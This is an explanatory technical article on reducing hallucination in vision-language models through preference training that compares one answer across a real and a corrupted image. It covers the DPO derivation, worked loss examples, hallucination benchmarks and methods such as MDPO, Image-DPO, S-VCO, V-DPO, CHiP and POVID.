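# Training Vision-Language Models with Corrupted Images as Rejected Examples

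## Vision-language models, invented details and preference training

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. These models read scans and documents, describe photographs and guide robots. Some of their fluent answers describe things that the image does not show, because the model relies on what is usually true instead of what is in the image. One remedy pairs the same correct answer with two images, the real one and a corrupted or mismatched one. Training then makes the answer more probable with the real image than with the other, which serves as the rejected example. The method is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

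### From image to answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the patch. A connector, usually a very small network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors, called visual tokens, together with the question's tokens, which are words and pieces of words.

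According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder of the open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, averages neighbouring patches down to 256 visual tokens and passes these through a linear layer into the language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a two-layer connector that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one token. The language model then processes each visual token much as it processes a word, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL.

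The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$, given an image $m$ and a question $q$, is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid m, q) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid m, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has already written. The image is one of several inputs, and the formula doesn't require the output to depend on it. If the question alone makes one word very likely, the visual tokens have to outweigh that effect for the model to favor a different word.

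A language prior is what a vision-language model would answer from the question and its training text alone, without the image. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with a benchmark called ViLP, which uses generated pictures that defy expectation, such as a football in the shape of a torus, or doughnut. A model that calls this ball a sphere has given the answer that fits nearly every football in its training text. People answer about 98% of the benchmark's questions correctly.

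### Why the prior is strong

The usual explanation is the amount of training data. According to Luo and colleagues, a typical vision-language model is trained on several orders of magnitude less image-text data than the text used to train its language model. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 used throughout this literature, was trained on 558,000 image-text pairs and then 665,000 instruction examples, according to *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Some training recipes also freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector, which leaves the language model's tendencies unchanged.

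Scarcity is a weaker explanation for newer models. The Qwen Team trained only the connector of Qwen3-VL on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on roughly 2.1 trillion more. But the 2.1 trillion included text-only data to protect the model's command of language, and the team started from a language model already trained on text. The prior is part of what makes a language model good, because "sphere" is an excellent prediction after a question about the shape of a football.

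Image-text data also introduce biases. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) examined the objects that four models invented when describing photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection with labelled objects. About half of the invented objects in an image were among the ten most common in the collection. In pictures with a dining table, more than half were among the ten objects that most often appear with one.

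The words a model has already written in its answer can also lead it to invent details. An older captioning system described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared that mistake with the guesses of two simpler models. The model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first, while the model given only the image proposed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

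Current models still do this, though less than their predecessors. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) collected pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. For each model, they kept only the cases in which it gave the conventional answer without the image. On the main set of pictures, eleven open models favoured the image-supported answer in 64 to 82% of these cases. The figures for three commercial models were 90% (GPT-6.1 Sol), 92% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 95% (Gemini 4 Argon). These are not strictly comparable with the open models' figures, because the commercial models completed the sentence freely and the researchers dropped the 10 to 12% of replies that matched neither answer.

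### Missed, overridden or misled

A model that calls the ring-shaped ball a sphere may have missed the ring. Some models shrink every image to 336 or 224 pixels a side, which removes small details. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred images at the size the model receives, the strongest blur lowered the share of image-supported answers by 20 to 48 percentage points in the seven models they tested this way.

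A model may instead perceive an image correctly but answer from what it expects to see. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, using pictures such as a blue banana, which a model may call yellow. They ran ten models on 493 pictures with altered colours and on the ordinary versions, then measured how much the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, differed between the two. If wrong answers came from poor perception, this difference should be smaller when the model answered "yellow". In eight of the ten models, it varied by less than 10% between right and wrong answers. The exceptions, the smaller and larger versions of LLaVA-1.5, deviated in opposite directions. A simple classifier could also identify the colour from early layers about equally well whether the model answered correctly or not.

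If a classifier can extract the colour, the information is present, but later layers may not be able to use it. To test whether they do, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the activations for the altered picture with those for the ordinary one in nine models. Between 60 and 84% of the outputs switched from the image's answer to the conventional one, which shows that the activations drive the answer. The margin between the two candidate words at the last layer tracked success and failure far better than the strength of the encoding did.

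Behavioural tests support the same conclusion. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) examined cases in which a model had correctly answered every preliminary question about the visual evidence. Among these cases, final accuracy was lower in all five models when the language prior was very strong, and rewording the text to weaken the prior could change the answer. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) likewise traces errors in four models to the step between the evidence and the decision, whereas an older view attributed most such errors to perception.

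The question itself can also mislead a model. In one version of ViLP, each question follows a sentence that points to the conventional answer; for the football, it would be a remark about footballs being round. LLaVA-1.5-13B got 35% of the unusual pictures right with that sentence and 42% without it. Adding the sentence raised GPT-4o's score from 56% to 66%, and Luo and colleagues suspect that it helped the model work out what the question was about. Both models are old now, but the problem is general. Wang and colleagues show a small model, Bunny, accepting a false description of the picture because the question presupposed it.

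Preference training cannot recover a detail that the encoder discarded. When the detail is present but overridden, editing the image achieves little. Vankadaru and DuTell sharpened the surprising object and raised its contrast, but the share of image-supported answers did not rise reliably in any of nine models. In such cases the correction probably has to happen inside the model, where preference training acts.

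### Hallucination and grounding

Hallucination here means text that states something the image does not support. Grounding means that an answer depends on the evidence supplied, so it changes when the relevant evidence changes. An answer can be free of hallucination without being grounded. For example, a model asked the shape of an ordinary football in a picture can correctly answer "sphere" without using the picture. GPT-4o answered 92% of ViLP's conventional questions correctly when it was given the hinting sentence but no image. A model can also depend heavily on the picture and still misread it.

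Even a well-grounded model should sometimes rely on prior knowledge instead of the image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested five models by asking what is normally true of an object while showing them an altered picture of it. Accuracy fell from 86–96% without a conflict to 18–56% with one, because the models reported what the picture showed rather than what is normally true.

### How researchers count hallucinations

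The measures below are common in the literature on corrupted images. They mostly count false statements, so a better score is only indirect evidence of better grounding.

**CHAIR** (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) comes from Rohrbach and colleagues. It checks the objects in a caption against the object labels of the photograph and the captions that people wrote for it, and gives two rates:

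$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

If a caption describes a woman with a phone sitting on a bench, but the image contains no bench, one of the caption's three objects is false. The caption scores one third on the first measure and counts as a full failure on the second. CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object and ignores colours, shapes, numbers and positions, so it would not penalise a caption for calling the ring-shaped football a sphere.

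CHAIR also ignores omissions, so a model can improve its score by saying less. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of the objects present that the caption mentions. The prompt's wording also affects the results. When Li and colleagues asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", LLaVA's captions grew by about 40% and the share containing a hallucination rose from 33% to 63%. Recent work tends to fix the prompt and length limit. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description and caps it at 512 tokens.

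**Object HalBench** applies the CHAIR calculation to the free-form answers of current models. The version that Wang and colleagues use has 300 instances and eight differently worded prompts, so the result depends less on a single phrasing. The benchmark still has CHAIR's other limitations.

**POPE** (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) uses yes-or-no questions instead of captions. Li and colleagues ask the model whether a named object is in the image, and half of the questions name objects that are not. They choose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that usually appear alongside the objects in the image. The last choice most strongly tests whether the model relies on its prior instead of the image. The full test has 27,000 questions on three collections of 500 images each, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic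 Hallucination Detection* (2025).

Yes-or-no answers are simple to score, but a bias towards "yes" can distort the summary figures. One model in the original 2023 tests answered yes 96% of the time. Its accuracy was 53%, only slightly better than random guessing, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was a more respectable 68. POPE tests only whether a model can tell if objects are present, and a model that does well may still include invented details when it writes at length.

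**MMHal-Bench** uses open-ended questions. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) introduced it with 96 image-question pairs across eight question categories and twelve object topics. GPT-4 rates each answer from zero to six, and the ratings are also used to calculate a hallucination rate. This method catches errors that object lists cannot, but it relies on GPT-4's judgement. With only 96 questions, a hallucination rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so small gaps between models are unreliable.

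**AMBER** supplies more detailed object labels. The part most relevant here asks models to describe about 1,000 images. It reports four measures: a version of CHAIR; the share of responses with any hallucination; how closely the invented objects match those that people tend to imagine; and coverage, the share of labelled objects that the response mentions. Coverage helps show whether a model hallucinates less because it mentions fewer objects. When Wang and colleagues trained Bunny with their own method, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 65% to 38%, but coverage also fell, from 76% to 67%. In LLaVA-1.5, the share with a hallucination fell by ten points and coverage held steady. AMBER's descriptive task mainly tests objects, and it barely tests whether a model describes shapes or relations correctly.

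**HallusionBench**, by Guan and colleagues (2023), comes closest to testing grounding. It contains yes-or-no questions about charts, maps, optical illusions and similar figures, many of which also appear in an edited version that changes the correct answer. A model that relies on what it has learned about the original will get the edited version wrong. However, the questions are narrow, and answering them correctly does not show that a model's long description of an ordinary photograph would be accurate.

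### Direct preference optimization

In preference training, someone compares two answers to the same input $x$, here an image and a question, and marks one answer, $y_w$, as better than the other, $y_l$. For the odd football, $y_w$ might be "torus" and $y_l$ "sphere". Two answers to the same image form a response pair. The older method trains a separate reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train without the reward model.

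The derivation begins with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two rewards into the probability that one answer beats the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so equal rewards give one half.

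Next comes the aim of the older recipe: a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from where the model started. The starting point is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible model under this aim has a known form:

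$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. The partition function $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum in practice because there are too many possible answers.

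Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward: $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since the reference model. The second depends on the input and not on the answer. Both answers in a response pair share one input, so when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that the trained model $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model can supply. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio of the two, the trained model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the resulting Bradley-Terry probability, averaged over the data:

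$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives "torus" a probability of 0.10 and "sphere" 0.60. Before training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of "torus" to 0.20 and halves that of "sphere" to 0.30, the difference between the logarithms is about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Wang and colleagues use, the loss falls to 0.626. The model would still answer "sphere". The loss depends on how the probabilities change relative to the reference model, so an answer can have a positive implicit reward and still be the less likely of the two.

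In the same example, raising the Bradley-Terry probability to 90% with $\beta = 1$ requires the odds of "torus" against "sphere" to grow to nine times the reference model's. With $\beta = 0.1$, they must grow to about 3.5 billion times the reference model's. Training with a low $\beta$ therefore keeps changing the odds long after training with a high $\beta$ would have nearly stopped, and lets the model move further from the reference model. Such large ratios are more plausible for long answers, where small changes at each of several hundred tokens multiply. The gradient is also larger for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

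The loss treats the input $x$ as a single block, which is a weakness when training a vision-language model. If the chosen answers can usually be recognised from their wording, the model can learn to prefer them without using the picture. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) found something similar with text in *Context Blindness in DPO*. After ordinary DPO, removing a helpful caption from the input barely changed how strongly the model preferred the better answer. An image pair prevents this by keeping the answer the same and changing the picture. But because the two sides then have different inputs, the partition functions no longer cancel, as Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*.

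## The training loss that compares one answer across two images

### Learning from response pairs without the images

The case for comparing images began with an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They used DPO to train two copies of Bunny, a model with about three billion parameters, on 10,000 response pairs from Silkie, a collection of AI-ranked answers to questions about images. They trained one copy with the images and the other with every image deleted. The two models scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have done slightly better.

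The result suggests that DPO learned little from the images that it could not have learned from the text. It does not show that the models had stopped using images, since both received them when they answered the benchmark's questions. A modest benefit from training with images would also have been hard to detect, because MMHal-Bench is small and DPO with images raised Bunny's score by just 0.17 points out of six. But ordinary DPO also failed to improve when the researchers gave it more pairs, which fits the idea that it was not using part of each pair.

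A model can lower its loss using the text alone because the two answers in a response pair usually differ in more than their accuracy. For example, one answer might describe a kitchen table with a cup and a plate, while the other adds a vase of fresh flowers that brightens the room. If rejected answers tend to be more ornate, or to mention more of the things people expect in kitchens, the model can lower its loss by making such phrases less likely for every image, without checking whether this particular table has a vase on it. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* that the two answers often differ in wording and style rather than in anything visible.

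The arithmetic of the loss allows this. The log-probability of an answer $y$, given an image $m$ and a question $q$, splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(y \mid m, q) = \log \pi(y \mid q) + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid m, q)}{\pi(y \mid q)}$$

The first part is the language prior. The second is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the answer and the image, given the question. The PMI is zero if the image does not change the answer's probability, about 2.3 if the image makes the answer ten times as likely, and negative if it makes the answer less likely. Ordinary DPO uses only the sum of the two parts, so a change in the prior can lower the loss just as well as a change in the PMI.

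Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much of each change occurs in practice in *V-DPO*. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO on response pairs and tracked the gap in log-probability between the accurate answer and the hallucinated one. The gap grew by 18.5 with the image present and by 7.6 when they replaced the visual input with zeros, which approximates having no image. About two-fifths of what the model had learned was therefore a preference between texts. This preference has some use, since a model less inclined to mention vases will invent fewer of them, but it doesn't make the answer depend more on the picture.

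A test with damaged images suggests the same. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, added severe noise to 100 images and found that LLaVA-1.5, after preference training on text, kept giving the preferred answers. Its performance on the clean and noisy images differed by only 9%. They conclude that the model had mostly memorised which texts to prefer. This is only suggestive, because a model can answer many questions about ordinary photographs correctly by guessing what is usually true, even without preference training.

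### The image-pair loss

Wang and colleagues responded by building pairs in which the image is the only thing that varies. The question and the correct answer $y_w$ stay the same. One side of the pair has the real image $m$, and the other has a corrupted version $m'$, which in their case is a random crop of the original. The loss is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m', q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m', q)}\right)$$

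This loss has the same form as the DPO loss. The first term inside the brackets is the implicit reward for giving the correct answer with the real image, and the second is the implicit reward for giving the same answer with the corrupted image. Their difference is the margin. The function $\sigma$ converts the margin into the Bradley-Terry probability that the real image is preferred to the corrupted one, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

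Regrouping the four log-probabilities makes the effect easier to see. Write $\Delta$ for a model's gap, meaning the log-probability of the correct answer with the real image minus its log-probability with the corrupted one. Then

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}]\big)$$

Training lowers this loss only by making the model's gap wider than the reference model's. How well the model distinguished the two images before training does not lower the loss, because the loss measures only the change from that initial gap.

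The gap is also a difference between two PMIs. Both $\log \pi(y_w \mid m, q)$ and $\log \pi(y_w \mid m', q)$ contain the same language prior, $\log \pi(y_w \mid q)$, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$\Delta = \text{PMI}(y_w; m \mid q) - \text{PMI}(y_w; m' \mid q)$$

Comparing the same answer across two images cancels any change that makes the answer more likely by the same factor for every image, so neither the gap nor the loss changes. In Xie and colleagues' measurements, the text-only shift on image pairs was exactly zero because both sides contain the same text. If the corrupted image carried no information, its PMI with the answer would be zero, and the gap would equal the PMI between the answer and the real image.

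In an untrained model, this gap can even have the wrong sign. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 captions, each with one image that matched it and one that contradicted it, and measured the model's perplexity on the captions, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. On average, perplexity was lowest with no image and highest with the matching image. The matching image therefore made the caption less likely than no image did, so its PMI was negative. Format may explain part of this, if a model given an image tends to write something other than a short caption, but it would not explain why perplexity was higher with the matching image than with the contradictory one.

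### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the correct answer a log-probability of −12 with the real image and −13 with the corrupted one, a gap of 1. After some training, these log-probabilities are −10 and −16, a gap of 6. The implicit reward is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 with the real image and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 with the corrupted one. The margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474, down from 0.693 at the start.

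The answer is now about seven times as likely as before with the real image and about one-twentieth as likely with the corrupted one. More than half of the margin therefore comes from the drop with the corrupted image. The table also shows two other outcomes that training could have reached from the same starting point.

| State of the model | Real image | Corrupted image | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
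| Reference model | −12 | −13 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Answer rises with the real image, falls with the corrupted one | −10 | −16 | 6 | 0.474 |
| Answer rises equally with both | −7 | −8 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Answer falls with both, but further with the corrupted one | −14 | −20 | 6 | 0.474 |

In the third row, the answer has become about 150 times as likely with either image, but the loss is unchanged. A change in the language prior doesn't lower this loss, whereas with a response pair it could have lowered the loss considerably. The last row shows a weakness of this loss, which is as low as in the second row even though the correct answer is now less likely with the real image than it was before training.

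The loss also does not include a wrong answer, so a model could widen the gap for "torus" between the two images while still giving "sphere" a higher probability. For this reason, most methods use the image pair alongside a response pair.

### MDPO's three terms

The method that Wang and colleagues call MDPO adds three losses with equal weight:

$$L_{\text{MDPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{anchor}}$$

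The first is ordinary DPO on the response pair, with the real image. The second is the image-pair loss. The third addresses the falling likelihood in the last row of the table:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)} - \delta\right)$$

The anchor value $\delta$ is zero by default, so this term favours a positive implicit reward for the correct answer with the real image. In the worked example, that reward is 0.2 and the anchor loss is 0.598. If the answer's log-probability had fallen to −14, the reward would be −0.2 and the anchor loss would be 0.798. The anchor distinguishes these two outcomes, which have the same image-pair loss. It is a penalty rather than a hard limit, so the other terms can outweigh it.

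Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B for three passes over the 10,000 pairs, using the same settings for MDPO and ordinary DPO. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The table below gives the results on two of their three benchmarks. For Bunny, it also includes versions of MDPO without one of the two new terms.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench: answers with a false object | Object HalBench: share of mentioned objects that are false |
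|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, before training | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 8.9% |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 7.6% |
| Bunny, MDPO without the image pair | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% | 7.1% |
| Bunny, MDPO without the anchor | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% | 5.7% |
| Bunny, MDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 4.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 15.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 13.0% |
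| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% | 9.8% |

MDPO beat ordinary DPO on every measure in the table, for both models. The clearest gains are on Object HalBench, where MDPO cut the share of LLaVA's answers with a false object by 19 percentage points from the untrained model, compared with about six for DPO. LLaVA's improvement on MMHal-Bench is much less certain, because its hallucination rate fell only from 57% to 54%, or about three questions out of 96. Much of MDPO's lead over DPO on that benchmark is due to DPO making the model worse. The results on AMBER, the third benchmark, were similar, except that Bunny's coverage fell.

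Wang and colleagues conclude from the component tests that the image pair matters more than the anchor. The separate effects support this. Adding the image pair to DPO lowered Bunny's share of Object HalBench answers with a false object by ten points, while adding the anchor lowered it by four. But the two terms together helped more than the sum of their separate effects, especially on MMHal-Bench, where the image pair alone added 0.22 to the score, the anchor alone added 0.08, and both added 0.68. Some of this may be noise, since the benchmark is small. Widening the gap may also be much more useful when the model cannot do it by making the correct answer less likely.

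MDPO also improved with more training pairs, while ordinary DPO did not. Bunny, trained with MDPO on 10,000 pairs, scored 2.96 on MMHal-Bench, close to the 3.01 of Qwen-VL-Chat, a larger model trained with ordinary DPO on all 80,000 pairs in Silkie. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that the objective can matter more than the amount of data. But the two models have different architectures and started at different levels of performance, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

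Domain experts also compared Bunny's MMHal-Bench answers after the two kinds of training. They rated MDPO's answer better than or equal to DPO's in 89% of cases and worse in 11%. The 89% includes ties, so the experts may have preferred MDPO's answer less often than that. Still, the result shows that the improvement isn't confined to GPT-4's ratings.

Jiang and colleagues developed almost the same objective, which combines a response-pair loss, an image-pair loss and a term like the anchor. They train first on the pairs the model is most certain about, then on harder ones.

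### Image pairs alone, and images that trade places

Luo and colleagues' method, Image-DPO, drops the response pair. Each training example consists of one question, one answer, a good image and a corrupted one, and the only loss is the comparison between the images. Dropping the pair removes the need for a wrong answer, but also the only term that directly compares right and wrong answers, and Luo and colleagues do not add an anchor. The model being trained writes the questions and answers, using pictures from existing collections and new ones made with image generators.

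Luo and colleagues justify their loss partly with theory. The derivation of DPO does not carry over exactly because the two images have separate partition functions, but they show that their loss is an upper bound on the objective of the older reinforcement-learning recipe. Lowering the loss therefore limits how high that objective can be. Such a bound can be loose, in which case lowering the loss may have little effect on the objective. The paper's main formula also omits the logarithms around the two probability ratios, so code that copies it would lack a step that appears in the DPO derivation the paper follows.

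A control experiment provides more persuasive evidence. Corrupted images might help by exposing the model to more varied pictures, whatever the loss compares. To test this, Luo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on response pairs in which both answers came with the same corrupted image. On the unusual pictures in ViLP, with the misleading sentence included, this model got 31% right. Image-DPO got 34%, ordinary DPO on their generated data got 31%, and the original model got 30%. Image-DPO's lead over the control supports the idea that comparing images helps, but the lead is about 19 questions out of 600.

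Image-DPO's largest gain is harder to interpret because some of it could come from a change in answer format. Cambrian-8B, another open model, improved from 9% to 21% on the same questions. Before training, it failed to give the required one-word answer in 62% of cases, and Luo and colleagues counted a correct answer in most of those responses. Without the misleading sentence, format caused fewer problems, and the score still rose from 33% to 39%.

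Every loss that always prefers the original image has another weakness. Cropping or noise leaves visible traces, and a model can learn to make any answer less likely when it detects them. This widens the gap between the answer's likelihood with the original image and with the corrupted one, without teaching the model anything about the object in question. Wu and colleagues designed their method, S-VCO, to block this shortcut. It uses two intact images that differ in one detail, such as a dog in one and a cat in the other, and a correct answer for each.

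S-VCO first splits the image comparison in two by adding a third condition in which the model receives no image. Let $\rho(y \mid m)$ be the same probability ratio as in the DPO loss, now with its image shown, and write $\varnothing$ for the missing image. The losses for the dog answer $y$, the dog image $m$ and the cat image $m'$ are

$$L_{\text{attend}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_1[\log \rho(y \mid m) - \log \rho(y \mid \varnothing)]\big)$$

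$$L_{\text{reject}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_2[\log \rho(y \mid \varnothing) - \log \rho(y \mid m')]\big)$$

The attend loss falls when the PMI between the dog answer and the dog image rises above its value in the reference model. The reject loss falls when the PMI between the dog answer and the cat image drops below its reference value. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, the two margins add up to the margin in the ordinary image-pair loss. With separate losses, however, a large margin on one side can't fully compensate for a poor one on the other. In MDPO's image term, a model could reduce the loss just by making the answer less likely for the wrong image.

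S-VCO then repeats both losses with the roles reversed. The cat answer should become more likely with the cat image and less likely with the dog image. Each image now matches one answer but not the other, so the model can no longer reduce the loss by making every answer less likely whenever an image looks edited. The reversal only works if the second image has a true answer of its own. A crop or a noisy copy usually doesn't, so S-VCO needs matched pairs of images rather than corrupted ones.

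To test the reversal, Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B, a newer open model, with and without it. The model's average improvement across nine measures of hallucination, visual detail, reading and general ability was 8.6% with the reversal and 6.0% without it. Ordinary supervised training on the same images and answers, with no contrast between them, made the model 2.0% worse on average, so the gain came from the comparison and not just from the extra examples.

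The same experiments are less favourable to MDPO. When Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on their matched images, ordinary DPO improved the average by 7.5% and MDPO by only 1.4%. On the newer model, both methods improved it by 4.7%. A likely reason is that the answers in these pairs differ only in the detail that the images change, so the wording reveals less about which answer is preferred, and the response pairs already teach the model most of what it needs to learn about using the image. An image term seems to help more when the response pairs teach this poorly on their own.

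### Changing the training aim and the text comparisons

V-DPO goes back a step, to the reward-minus-penalty aim from which DPO derives its loss. Xie and colleagues add a third term:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid m, q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m, q)\big] + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid m, q)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid q)\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The new term grows as the model's predictions with the image differ more from its predictions without it. It equals the average PMI between the image and the answers the model would give. V-DPO makes a high PMI part of the goal, whereas the image-pair loss widens a PMI difference on selected examples.

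Solving for the reward as in DPO gives a new margin. For a preferred combination of image and answer, marked $w$, and a rejected one, marked $l$, it is

$$\beta\big[\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l\big] - \alpha\big[\text{PMI}_w - \text{PMI}_l\big]$$

The minus sign lowers the margin when the preferred side depends more on the image. A lower margin means a higher loss and a larger gradient, so training keeps widening the gap after ordinary DPO would have slowed. In the worked example, the PMI difference after training is 6. With $\alpha = 0.025$, Xie and colleagues' recommended setting for their synthetic data, the margin drops from 0.5 to 0.35 and the loss rises from 0.474 to 0.533. If both sides depend equally on the image, the extra term is zero and V-DPO behaves like ordinary DPO. The researchers treat the PMI term as a constant when computing each gradient, to keep the text-only predictions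 stable.

V-DPO can use either kind of pair. On image pairs, it widened the gap by 11.0, compared with 9.4 for ordinary DPO on the same data. On response pairs, it reduced the text-only shift from 7.6 to 6.4 and slightly increased the total shift. Both changes are in the intended direction, though most of the text-only learning remained.

The effect on benchmarks was small. Trained on Xie and colleagues' 5,000 synthetic pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 53% on MMHal-Bench with V-DPO and 59% with ordinary DPO. On POPE, its F1 score was 86.9 with V-DPO and 86.4 with ordinary DPO. With 5,000 pairs written by human correctors, the two methods tied on AMBER, at 27.3% of responses with a hallucination. On the synthetic data, the strongest setting moved the model far from its starting point and made hallucination worse. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study cases where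 a correct answer depends on the language prior.

CHiP keeps the image pair and makes the text comparison finer. A long description may contain one invented object among fifty accurate words, and ordinary DPO then lowers the probability of the whole text without identifying the error. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, use descriptions in which people had corrected a model's mistakes, so the changed passages are easy to locate. Their objective is

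$$L_{\text{CHiP}} = L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{response}} + \lambda L_{\text{segment}} + \gamma L_{\text{token}}$$

The response term is ordinary DPO. The segment term applies the same loss but gives extra weight to the words that differ between the two descriptions, then divides by the weighted length so that longer descriptions gain no advantage. The token term adds up, token by token, how far the model's predictions have moved from the reference model's on each description, and compares the two totals. The image term is the same as in MDPO, and there is no anchor.

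Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on 5,000 of these corrected descriptions. The share of Object HalBench answers with a false object was 14.1% before training, 11.0% after ordinary DPO and 4.9% after CHiP. Adding only the image term to DPO gave 9.8%, and adding only the two finer text terms gave 9.2%. On a set of 300 answers, either addition alone means only about four or five fewer faulty answers than DPO, compared with about 18 fewer for the full method. The result therefore supports the combination rather than the image pair alone. MDPO's component tests showed the same pattern, with a different second component.

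### Corrupted images as a source of wrong answers

Slightly earlier work also feeds corrupted images to a model during preference training, but it uses them to produce wrong answers, which become the rejected text.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of this kind, called POVID, in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's training data and treated the existing answers as correct. They produced rejected answers in two ways. GPT-4V rewrote the correct answers to include plausible errors, such as absent objects that often appear with those shown, wrong colours or wrong relations between objects. They also added noise to the images and had the model being trained respond to them.

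The noise makes the model rely on its language prior. In one example, the image shows a knife and a plate, and the model has to name the next object after the text mentions a knife. With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more likely than the correct word, "plate". With heavy noise, the model describes the noise instead, and "pixel" becomes the most likely word. The noise level therefore has to stay within a certain range.

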